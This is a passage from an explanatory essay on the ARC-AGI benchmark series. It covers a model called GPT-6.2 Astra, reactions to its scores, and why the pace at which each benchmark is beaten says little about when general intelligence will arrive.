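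In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi writes that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which suggests where the gap might lie. Inferring an unstated goal is one of the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test, but a goal in its games is a state of the board, and the game confirms it when the player reaches it. No such signal confirms a model's guess about a person's unstated wishes. This is one writer's impression of a different version of the model, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't prove much.

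ARC's defenders have mostly been modest about what it measures. Case and Danger compare the original puzzles to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits used as a first test of machine vision, and say that ARC was meant to detect the bare minimum of fluid intelligence. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of general intelligence and that there may never be a single test for the whole. A low score was therefore always better evidence than a high one, because being able to learn a simple game is necessary for general intelligence but may be far from sufficient.

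### Scores and dates

According to Live Science, OpenAI president Greg Brockman suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on the model as the point when general intelligence was created. ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming that the model is generally intelligent. TNW quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

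That is a change of tone from December 2025, when Knoop was still talking of science fiction, but neither he nor Chollet has said that existing methods are enough. Knoop's forecast that ARC-AGI-3 would need new ideas is hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether Astra contains any. Sceptics can no longer say that a benchmark built to expose what reasoning models lack will stay difficult for them for years.

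ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI models for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for about one, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. These intervals are an unreliable basis for a forecast because they depend on more than the models' ability. By the end of 2025, the four largest American developers were all reporting ARC scores when they released a model, so the later versions attracted far more effort than the first did in 2019. The designers also aim each version at whatever current models do badly. They intend the series to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, and the time it takes to close one part of that gap is weak evidence about the size of the rest.

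The claim that new ideas are needed does not imply a date for general intelligence. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named toby drew an alarming conclusion from an interview with Chollet: if computers and data are already sufficient and only one clever idea is missing, that idea could come tomorrow. It could equally take 30 years. Someone who doubts existing methods may therefore expect general intelligence sooner than someone who thinks those methods will reach it slowly.

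Even if a method is sufficient in principle, as the optimist claims, it can be slow in practice. Knoop pointed out in 2025 that reasoning models depend on background knowledge and answer checks that someone has to assemble for each field, which is expensive. He expected even the technology of 2025 to take another five to ten years to spread through business. If he is right, when machines can do most human work depends heavily on investment, which ARC scores don't measure.

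Chollet has proposed a different sign that general intelligence has arrived, which is that nobody can any longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines. ARC Prize is working on a fourth version of its benchmark, which Case and Danger describe as a test of open-ended innovation. If its designers can still find such tasks, that will be new evidence against the third step of the optimistic argument, but how long it takes to find them may be more informative.
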